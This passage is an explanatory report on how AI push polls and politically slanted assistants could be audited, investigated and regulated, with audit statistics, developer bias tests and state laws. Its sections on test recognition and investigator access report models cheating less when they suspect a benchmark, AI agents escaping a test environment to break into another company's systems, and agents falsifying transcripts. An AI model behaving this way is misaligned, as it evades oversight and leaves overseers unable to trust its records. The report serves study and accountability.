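Complaints from voters have a base-rate problem too. If 1 percent of people in ordinary conversations suspected manipulation, 100,000 conversations would produce about 1,000 mistaken suspicions, while 100 real cases could produce at most 100 correct ones. But a push poll can be exposed even if only a small share of the people called become suspicious. If 8 percent of the 6,400 people who took the call about Velden became suspicious, that would be about 500 people, and a reporter might need to hear from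 only a few of them.

AAPOR advises anyone who suspects a push poll to write down the questions and ask who is calling, how many people they are calling, and how they will use the responses. A push poller may lie, but a reporter can check what the caller said against other evidence.

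## Can comparing many replies expose a slanted assistant?

When an assistant tells a voter that residents lost trust in Nora Velden over the lead report, the voter can't know how it would have described the other candidate. A paired-prompt audit can find out by asking the assistant the same questions hundreds of times, changing only one detail, such as the candidate's name, and comparing the replies statistically. Unlike a detector that has to judge the purpose of a single text, an audit only has to count how often a given feature appears in replies about each candidate, so it can reveal a slant too small to notice in one reply.

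### How does an audit work?

The auditor starts with questions that voters might really ask, and writes each one twice. If Velden's opponent is called Owen Marsh, one pair might be:

> What should I know about Nora Velden's record on drinking water?

> What should I know about Owen Marsh's record on drinking water?

The questions should not assume anything damaging, because the auditor wants to see what the assistant adds by itself. A separate set can put the same false premise into questions about each candidate, to test whether the assistant corrects it more often for one of them.

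Next, the auditor sends each question in a new conversation, so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. A model's wording varies from one reply to the next, so one reply per question isn't enough. The auditor should also decide in advance what to count, such as replies containing a damaging premise that wasn't in the question and that the public record doesn't support.

Before scoring, the auditor replaces both names with "the candidate" and shuffles the replies. This keeps scorers who dislike Velden from judging replies about her differently, although a detail such as her job may still identify her.

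The last step is to compare the two rates, usually with a two-proportion test:

> z = (rate for Velden − rate for Marsh) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of all replies that contain a damaging premise, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of replies about each candidate. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance alone in about one audit in 20. Suppose scorers find damaging premises in 46 of 1,140 replies about Velden and 23 of 1,140 about Marsh. Then z is 2.81, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one audit in 200.

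### How many replies does it take?

The number of replies depends mainly on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect:

> replies per candidate = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The rates for the two candidates are p₁ and p₂. The number 7.85 comes from testing at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap.

| Rate for one candidate (percent) | Rate for the other (percent) | Replies needed per candidate |
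|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 | 2 | 135 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 3 | 5,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 11,700 |

If 3,200 people in Velden's town each asked an assistant once about each candidate, even a gap as small as 4 versus 2 percent would mean that 128 of them got a damaging premise about her and 64 got one about Marsh.

The formula assumes independent replies. Asking 57 questions 20 times each also gives 1,140 replies, but replies to the same question tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the estimate of a candidate's rate is about as precise as one from 240 independent replies. Asking many different questions is therefore better than repeating a few.

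Scoring mistakes do less harm in an audit than in a search for individual cases. A scoring program with 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag 8.6 percent of the replies about Velden and 6.8 percent of those about Marsh. Most of these flags would be false alarms, but these errors would be about equally common for both candidates, so a gap would remain. The auditor would need about 3,440 replies per candidate to detect it, instead of 1,140. However, a scoring program that was itself biased against Velden could create a gap where none existed.

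Chance can also mislead an auditor who makes many comparisons. Someone who tests 40 pairs of candidates at the 5 percent level should expect about two significant gaps even if the assistant treats everyone alike. The auditor can guard against this by retesting the pairs that showed gaps on new replies.

### An audit of the 2024 presidential election

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues at Stanford and MIT wrote 573 questions, with 22 versions of each. They sent most of them to 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12 and collected millions of replies. Many of the questions differed only in whether they named Joe Biden, Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. One asked what controversies the candidate was the subject of, "if any", which let the model answer that there were none.

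The researchers also asked which candidate best fit various descriptions. The models tended to link Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt" and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". They linked all three candidates about equally with "weak", despite news stories about Biden's age and health. Cen and colleagues think this may reflect a safeguard that developers added.

Some versions of the questions began with a line about the user, such as "I am a Democrat". These lines changed every model's replies, generally most for Gemini models and least for GPT models. But the researchers measured only how much the replies differed, which doesn't show whether they were fair. A reply that explains an issue with examples chosen for a Democrat may differ a lot from the usual one without being slanted.

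Cen and colleagues did not analyze how often the replies contained unsupported premises, but others could do so with the data they published. They questioned the models through software developers' interfaces rather than the apps most people use, because the apps limited the number of questions and might have tailored replies to earlier chats. Companies often give their apps extra instructions and safeguards, so voters may have seen different answers. The researchers also asked for replies of no more than 100 words and cut off longer ones, which could have removed a closing question like the one about Velden's report.

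Collecting replies was cheap. About 2.5 million requests to OpenAI's models cost around $17,000, including credits OpenAI donated. At that price, the 2,280 replies in the Velden audit would cost about $16 to collect, far less than it would cost to have people score them.

### What have the developers tested?

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political even-handedness that varied the politics of the request instead of a candidate's name. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached a topic from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of health care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well, whether it had acknowledged opposing views, and whether it had refused to answer.

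In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94 and 97 percent. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. The ranking is uncertain because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

Because Anthropic was also using its own model to grade its own products, it had GPT-5 grade a sample of the replies. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test. This makes simple favoritism unlikely, but two models can agree because they overlook the same things. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, some disagreements arose because GPT-5 passed pairs in which one reply sounded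 helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

A high average could also hide a slant on a single topic. The test had about nine pairs per topic, so failing all nine on one topic would lower a model's average by only two-thirds of a percentage point. None of the three measures specifically checks for false premises. A model could help both sides equally thoroughly and still assume something untrue about one of them.

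OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies of OpenAI's models from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed bias mainly in reply to emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

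One of the five types of bias OpenAI tests for is language that amplifies the user's political stance, which is close to accepting a loaded premise. But the test leaves out behavior tied to web search, so it can't show whether an assistant would repeat a false page about Velden that her opponent had put online.

Newer models have since replaced those covered by both tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still includes "bias and integrity" among the company's standard safety tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to its 2025 test.

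### Comparing AI with a good discussion

An assistant can treat both sides equally and still mislead people about both. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) instead judges an AI by whether talking to it changes people's opinions in the way that informed discussion does. This standard comes from deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens state their views on policy, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then state their views again.

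The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls and recruited 4,088 Americans online. About three-quarters of them discussed some of the proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked with a model about travel. People who discussed the proposals tended to change their minds in the same direction as the citizens in the polls, while those who talked about travel did not. The six models had similar effects.

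The one clear difference was that the average views of Democrats and Republicans moved 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10 in the original polls, but did not move closer after conversations with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

The result is encouraging about the models' general influence on policy opinions, but it provides little evidence about planted claims, because a model could mislead people about one proposal and still match the polls fairly well across all 65. The study also had to leave out some important subjects, including immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. The same comparison isn't possible for a candidate like Velden, because nobody has held a deliberative poll on whether Velden would make a good mayor.

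Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a model could depart from a poll's result because it informed people better than the poll did. They recommend looking closely at any large difference instead of automatically counting it against the model.

| Audit | What the researchers varied | How they judged the results | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Candidate's name, details about the user, date | Software that compared texts, and GPT-4o mini | Chatbot apps |
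| Anthropic | Political side of the request | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Long conversations, politics outside the US |
| OpenAI | Political slant and tone of the question | GPT-5 | Web search |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Model and topic | Changes in people's opinions | Candidates, immigration |

No one appears to have published an audit that counts unsupported, damaging premises about candidates, so the rates of 4 and 2 percent in the Velden example are only illustrations.

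### What if the candidates really are different?

A gap between two candidates may reflect real differences between them rather than bias. If Velden really withheld a report and Marsh has never held office, a fair assistant will have more bad things to report about Velden. The same ambiguity affects the descriptions in the 2024 study, where a model that links Trump with "divisive" may be slanted or may be summarizing what many voters and journalists say about him. An assistant can also be unfair without showing a gap, for example by inventing a scandal about Marsh to match a real one about Velden.

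Counting only unsupported premises removes much of the difficulty, because a true statement about Velden no longer counts against the assistant. One candidate may still attract more false rumors than the other, and the assistant may simply repeat them. That would explain the gap, but voters would still be getting false information about that candidate.

Auditors can also invent two candidates, give the assistant biographies that differ only in name or party, and ask it to assess each person. Any consistent gap between the assessments must come from that difference. However, this method can't detect a slant against a particular person. If an operator has told the assistant to mention the lead report whenever someone asks about Velden, questions about invented people won't reveal it.

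A third approach keeps the real names but supplies the same facts about both:

> Town records show that [name] published a lead report two months late because the laboratory had to repeat its tests. Summarize this for a voter.

Suppose an assistant gets the same facts under two different names, and it describes a delay when the name is Marsh but a cover-up when it is Velden. The facts can't explain the difference. But the story can be true of only one of them, and an assistant that searches the web might notice that the other version is false.

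Finally, auditors could give experienced local reporters the same questions and sources as the assistant, and see whether the reporters' answers show a similar gap. People have biases too, so this can't provide a perfectly neutral standard. Even the answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias under its strict grading.

The methods work best together. Suppose replies about Velden are worse than those about Marsh, but the gap disappears with invented candidates from the same parties. The assistant is then probably drawing on something about Velden herself, from its training, instructions or the web. If the gap remains with invented candidates, party is a more likely explanation.

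### Slant that only some users see

An assistant might treat most users fairly and slant its replies only for people with certain characteristics. Suppose this happens to 1 in 500 user profiles. An auditor who tests n random profiles has this chance of including at least one of them:

> 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

The chance of including at least one profile that gets slanted replies reaches 95 percent at about 1,500 profiles, but the auditor may still not recognize it. If 2 percent of ordinary replies contain a damaging premise by accident, 1,500 replies will include about 30 accidental premises and about three slanted replies. The auditor would have to question all 33 profiles again, many times, to see which ones kept producing the premise.

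A slant this rare would affect about six of the 3,200 people who might ask about Velden. It could matter more in a national election. In a Pew survey, 8 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for election information. That is roughly 20 million people, and a slant affecting 1 in 500 of them would reach about 40,000.

If none of the 1,500 profiles shows a slant, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the slant affects fewer than about 1 in 500 profiles of the kind tested. Real users may differ from those profiles. Some assistants draw on months of earlier conversations, which an auditor with a new account can't reproduce. Adding "I am a Democrat" to a question is a crude substitute for that history, and Cen and colleagues don't expect people to describe themselves that way.

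Updates can also make an audit out of date. Cen and colleagues saw sudden, lasting changes in replies on three dates. One coincided with a new version of GPT-4o. On another, September 3, several Claude and GPT models changed together for no known reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to apologize when it declined to predict the vote. The cause may have been in the researchers' own software, because they had requested a fixed version of that model and it seems odd that two rival companies' models would change on the same day.

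Whatever the cause, an auditor who asked about Velden in August and Marsh in September could have mistaken such a change for bias. Asking about both on the same days avoids this mistake, but it doesn't help with a slant that appears only briefly. The instruction to Grok about South Africa came to light within about a day, and an audit the week before would have missed it.

### What if the model recognizes the test?

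A model may answer more carefully if it recognizes an audit, and hundreds of matched questions about two candidates for mayor don't look much like ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warns of a related problem: several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese-language news story, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

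A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what we would expect if they behaved well only when watched. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for greatly improved or worsened its performance, depending on whether the description was correct.

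*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment posted on the online forum LessWrong, found a stronger reaction, though its author calls the work very tentative. The author gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after the author added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. That line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so this result may not conflict with the earlier one.

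Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. Another LessWrong writer, cheema (2026), complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

These studies examined how AI agents behave, and none tested answers about candidates. But they suggest that auditors should hide what they are measuring. Auditors could use questions that real voters have asked, mix in requests about recipes or homework, and spread them over several days. If a model recognized the audit, it would probably become more careful about both candidates. That could hide a real difference in how it treats them, though it is unlikely to create a false one.

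Computer scientists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant behavior in a model that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

### From a gap to its cause

A well-designed audit whose result holds up in a second sample can show that the assistant planted more damaging claims about Velden than about Marsh, for the period and the kinds of users and questions tested. She could ask the company to fix this, and a newspaper could warn its readers, without either of them knowing the cause.

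The pattern doesn't prove that anyone intended it, since either an accident of training or an operator's secret instruction could produce rates of 4 and 2 percent. Further comparisons can narrow down the possibilities if the auditor can switch off web search or reach the same model through another product.

| Where the gap appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Only when web search is on | Pages that the assistant finds |
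| Only after users say they dislike Velden | Agreement with the user |
| Only in one operator's product | The operator's instructions or background material |
| In every product built on the model | Training, or the developer's design |

The third row shows why an audit of a developer's own app can't rule out slant in other products that use its model. Anthropic says businesses building on Claude don't have to follow its even-handedness standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A campaign's chatbot could therefore be slanted even though Claude does well in Anthropic's test.

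An AI interviewer run by a campaign would be much harder to audit than an assistant. The campaign decides whom to contact and what to ask, so an auditor can't send it 1,140 questions about each candidate. The auditor would have to collect conversations from voters who saved them, and people who felt something was wrong would be more likely to do so. The interviewer might also ask only about Velden, which would leave nothing to compare.

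Even when an audit traces a gap to one operator's product, the operator may have been careless rather than dishonest. It might have given the assistant local news articles without noticing that they repeated a rumor about the lead report. The replies would look the same if it had told the assistant to spread the rumor, so an auditor would need evidence such as the system prompt or the company's records to determine which happened.

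## What evidence beyond the outputs would settle the matter?

An investigator could tell a dishonest operator from a careless one using records much like those sought in investigations of telephone push polls. A complaint in Maine shows how much such records can prove.

### A suspected push poll in Maine

In September 2020, voters in a Maine state senate district got calls or texts asking them to take a survey by "Public Opinion Research". The survey praised the Republican candidate and criticized the Democrat. The local Democratic committee called it a push poll and complained to the state's election regulator. The pollster's name was untraceable online, and its phone number led only to an automated message.

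The Maine Ethics Commission's *Polling in State Senate Races* (2021) describes its staff's investigation of a survey that two Republican political committees had paid for. The committees handed over scripts, emails and results. Two months before the election, their contractor had questioned 200 people in each of 14 districts for $53,250, or about $19 per interview. In five districts it asked nothing that praised or attacked a candidate, and those interviews would have been a waste of money in a push poll. Emails written before the calls referred to them as polling. One committee said the results had led the party to double its radio spending for one candidate and cut spending on a race that didn't look competitive.

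The staff concluded that the purpose was research and recommended no action. The contractor had also produced more than 200 pages of tabulated results, which the staff considered decisive under Maine's definition of a push poll. An AI could produce such tables for any campaign in minutes, even if no one meant to read them. The emails are better evidence because their writers didn't yet know anyone would complain.

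People can still disagree about a survey's purpose after seeing the records. The Maine memo also describes surveys from 2006 in which callers made accusations against Baron Hill, a candidate for Congress in Indiana, and asked whether knowing this made people less likely to vote for him. The Federal Election Commission voted 3 to 2 that the surveys broke no rules. The majority pointed out that the callers asked 20 questions and that someone analyzed the answers, while the minority thought the questions were too inflammatory for the surveys to be a real attempt to learn people's opinions.

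### Who holds the records when an AI asks the questions?

Each fact that the Maine investigators looked for has a counterpart in an AI campaign.

| Telephone push poll | AI counterpart | Who holds it | Can outsiders get it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Identity of the operator and whoever pays it | Campaign, texting company, developer's billing department | Sometimes, from campaign spending reports |
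| Number of people called | Number of messages and conversations | Texting company, phone carriers, developer | Only if a company or its client volunteers it |
| How the caller chose them | Contact list and targeting rules | Campaign, texting company | Rarely |
| Full script | System prompt, background material and training objective | Operator, and the developer for its own training | Some developers publish prompts for their own apps |
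| Use of the answers | Stored replies, and what the campaign did with them | Campaign, texting company | Rarely, unless an authority demands it |

Spending reports are the easiest of these to get, but they rely on the campaign's own description of what it bought. The Maine committees had publicly reported paying for "polling", and a push poller could use the same word.

The records may also be spread over several companies. In Maine, the committees hired a consulting firm, which used a subcontractor to make the calls. An AI campaign could also involve a texting company and the model's developer, and the developer might know the texting company but not which candidate had hired it. Some campaigns may not use an outside developer's service. One company that Javaid interviewed, Akillion, lets people run their own language models, and its chief executive said many of its clients were running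 for office. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and if a campaign runs one on its own computers, the model's developer has no record of the conversations.

### What a system prompt can prove

The system prompt is the closest thing to a script. If it instructs an AI interviewer to pose as a neutral pollster and mention Nora Velden's lead report to everyone, an investigator hardly needs to analyze the conversations. If it has instructions to ask open questions and never bring up unproven charges, the operator probably didn't intend the interviewer to make the claim, although the background material could still contain it.

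Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts for their own chatbots. People can check these for an instruction to favor a candidate, but they have to trust that the published version is the one in use. The published prompts also don't cover other companies' products that use the same model. AAPOR's rule that pollsters must disclose a chatbot's instructions binds only those who accept its code.

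An investigator can't find a slant that comes from training by reading the prompt. They would need to know which answers the developer rewarded and which examples the model learned from. Developers publish general accounts of their goals, but outsiders can't normally inspect the training data of the leading commercial models. Even complete data might not explain why a model mentions a report in one small town.

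### What developers and phone companies can see

A developer can look for patterns across accounts and conversations that recipients of the messages never see together. In August 2024, OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian influence operation had used to write articles and social media comments about the American election. Information from Microsoft helped OpenAI find the accounts. In April 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 false political personas on social media. The operation used Claude to write comments and to decide when the personas should comment on, like or share other people's posts, which a reader couldn't have discovered from one comment.

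The same kind of record could expose a push poll, although neither operation was one. If 6,400 conversations in Velden's town all came from one account and all introduced the lead report, the developer could see the scale of the campaign and the prompt behind it. But developers decide what to investigate and publish, so we can't learn from their reports how many operations they missed. They also often delete business customers' conversations within weeks, and some customers arrange for them to keep none.

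Phone records can also identify a caller. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The recording alone would not have revealed who was responsible, but investigators traced the calls through phone companies to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who admitted arranging them. The FCC fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

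### Letting auditors in

Outside auditors could check a developer's records without making them public. So far, their access has depended on the developer's consent, and it can leave out important evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so even internal records need checking against other evidence.

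In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices and report incidents. They could in principle also look into a political slant, but Anthropic doesn't list that among their tasks.

### Reading the model's internal activity

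Some tools examine what a model computes while it writes. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to turn these numbers into a written description and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must contain.

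The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, as well as traits of the user that the model could infer from the conversation. This might help distinguish the possible causes of a planted claim. If an assistant says that Velden withheld the report, and the description shows that it has taken the user for one of Velden's opponents, it may be telling the user what it thinks they want to hear. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

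*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual units, or neurons, in a model before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behavior that the training had hidden. An investigator could use the same method on an open-weight model that a campaign had retrained, but would need a copy of the campaign's version.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made such tools a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says they are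 not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

These tools are also limited because they examine the model, while the person who wants to deceive voters in a push poll may be the operator. Suppose Velden's opponent gives an AI interviewer a false news story about the report and tells it to ask voters about local news. The model might treat the story as true and have no aim of hurting Velden. Its internal activity would then look innocent, but an email explaining why the campaign chose that story would show the intent to deceive.

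### How far do push-poll laws reach?

Investigators can demand records only if a rule gives them a reason to. Several American states regulate push polls, but mostly those conducted by telephone.

New Hampshire has one of the most detailed laws. The General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions* defines push-polling as calls on behalf of or against a candidate that convey information about an opponent, seem to come from an independent survey, and have a purpose other than genuine research. In a town election like Velden's, the calls count only if more than 500 of them connect and last under two minutes. The threshold is 2,000 for major offices such as governor and 200 for state representatives.

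A campaign that reached thousands of people with a long AI interview would probably still be covered by the two-minute rule. Many people hang up early, as they did on VKL's AI interviewer, and the law, read literally, counts those short calls toward its threshold. Collecting the answers wouldn't protect the campaign either, because New Hampshire's definition of research excludes any attempt to influence the participants. Text messages are the larger gap, since the definition refers to calls.

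Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Identification Required*, a push poller who asks about a candidate must first say that the call is a "paid political advertisement", identify the caller and the payer, and name the candidate the call supports or opposes. A caller who did this could no longer pass the call off as a survey. According to the Insights Association's *New Hampshire Push Poll Law*, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

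Maine's law is much narrower. Under the Maine Revised Statutes, a poll counts as a push poll only if it meets all five parts of a definition. Two of those parts are that the caller makes an untrue statement and that the polling organization does not collect or tabulate the results. An AI campaign that keeps every answer therefore falls outside the law, even if it lies to voters. The penalty for breaking the law is $500.

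Idaho and Nevada require telephone "persuasive polls", including automated ones, to disclose who paid for them, but the Idaho Legislature's *Persuasive poll concerning candidate must identify person or entity paying for poll* and the Nevada Legislature's *Persuasive poll concerning candidate* (2022) both put this disclosure at the end of the poll. Voters therefore hear the accusation before they learn who paid for the poll, and those who hang up early never find out.

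### Rules about AI

In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" voices under the federal law on automated calls, so callers need consent to use them in calls to cellphones. Callers must also identify who is responsible for the call. Political callers have a limited exemption for home landlines. The ruling doesn't cover the text messages that campaigns have mostly used, or require a caller to admit that a survey is meant to persuade. Courts may also give the ruling less weight now, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts need not accept the FCC's reading of that law.

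State laws on AI in California and North Dakota require less than Javaid reports. Javaid says campaigns in both states have to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence a purchase or a vote. A campaign that admits to using a bot is not liable under this section, even if it claims to be conducting a neutral survey. The law also covers only online communication, which may exclude ordinary text messages. The California Assembly voted 77 to 2 for a bill to revise the law, but a Senate committee held it back in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

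The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167*, in force since August 2025, requires a label on political content that uses AI to imitate a human visually or audibly, but exempts content that uses AI only to generate text. An AI interviewer with a human-sounding voice might therefore need the label, while one that sends texts would not. A companion law, described in KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising*, extends the state's ban on knowingly false political advertisements to calls and texts. The extended ban could apply to a caller who asks why Velden hid the report, though a question beginning with "if" would be harder to prosecute.

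In July 2026, New Jersey was still considering whether to require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to provide election information. Deseret News counts 29 states with laws on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or voices, but notes that these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates.

The European Union has broader rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. One misleading question would probably not qualify, and proving that thousands did would require the kind of experiment nobody has published.

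The EU regulation on political advertising is easier to apply. Since October 2025, it has required paid political messages to carry a label and name their sponsor, and it restricts the use of personal data to target them online. It covers messages designed to influence how people vote, so it should cover paid push polls, though a sponsor could still insist that the poll was research.

The table compares what these rules would require an AI push poller to reveal.

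| Rule | That a machine is asking | Who is paying | That the purpose is persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, phone calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maine, if nobody tabulates the answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Idaho and Nevada, phone polls | No | Yes, at the end | No |
| California, online bots | Yes, to avoid liability | No | No |
| North Dakota, AI voices and images | Yes | No | No |
| EU political advertising regulation | No | Yes | Yes |

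A disguised survey would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning and election interference. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 allows some campaign material but prohibits deception and voter targeting. A developer can cut off an operator much faster than a court can punish one, but it has to detect the misuse first, and it can't cut off an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

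### Would disclosure help?

Telling voters they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them much. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people knew a chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still changed their opinions of candidates. A university or newspaper could also use an AI to ask questions, so the disclosure gives a voter no reason to doubt a charge against Velden.

Naming the sponsor gives a voter a better reason to doubt what the questions imply, as the lawyer's name did for the students in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment. No study has tested the effect of naming the sponsor of an AI push poll, but the voter could at least pass the name on to a reporter. Fewer people may also reply if the sponsor is named, so the AI would change fewer votes even if each conversation were just as persuasive.

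Labels don't seem to change voters' opinion of AI-written campaign messages very much. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of 1,568 likely voters. In it, 51 percent found it unacceptable for campaigns to use AI to write fundraising emails and texts without disclosing it, and 46 percent found it unacceptable even with disclosure. These answers concern fundraising, and people may object even more to a fake survey.

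Dishonest operators can ignore any disclosure rule, but the rule would still make them easier to punish. A saved conversation and evidence of who sent it would be enough to prove that a campaign left out the required disclosure, so no one would have to prove that it meant to persuade people.

### Free speech and privacy

American courts strongly protect political speech, including harsh attacks and some lies. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In 2014 the federal appeals court that covers North Dakota struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements about ballot measures. That ruling casts doubt on North Dakota's ban on false advertisements. A ban on insinuating questions would face similar objections, and officials would have to decide which questions insinuate too much.

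A disclosure rule is easier to defend because a campaign can still ask whatever it likes. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a federal requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors. A rule against lying about a survey's purpose would also not affect honest anonymous critics, since they don't need to pose as pollsters.

Pollsters object that such rules can harm real research. People may answer differently if they know which campaign is paying, so AAPOR accepts that message testers often withhold the client's name. New Hampshire's earlier law exposed legitimate pollsters to fines of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *New Hampshire push poll law gets it wrong*. The state exempted genuine research in 2014. Another option is to let message testers name the client at the end, as Idaho requires of persuasive polls, and give the regulator the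 script and sample size in advance. This would burden small firms, but pollsters already have this information.

Disclosing the conversations themselves raises a more serious problem, because they may reveal voters' political opinions, health or family troubles. Voters who told an AI interviewer about these did not agree to share them with a government investigator. But the most useful records are the system prompt, the number of conversations and the rules for choosing voters, which contain little of this information. An investigator could start with those records and ask for a sample of conversations, with names removed, only if they looked suspicious.

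Campaigns also have secrets to protect, because a system prompt or a list of tested messages could help their opponents. The Maine committees asked the regulator to keep their polling results confidential for this reason. The staff gave the results to the commissioners in a sealed part of the file, so the regulator could examine the evidence without publishing the party's strategy.
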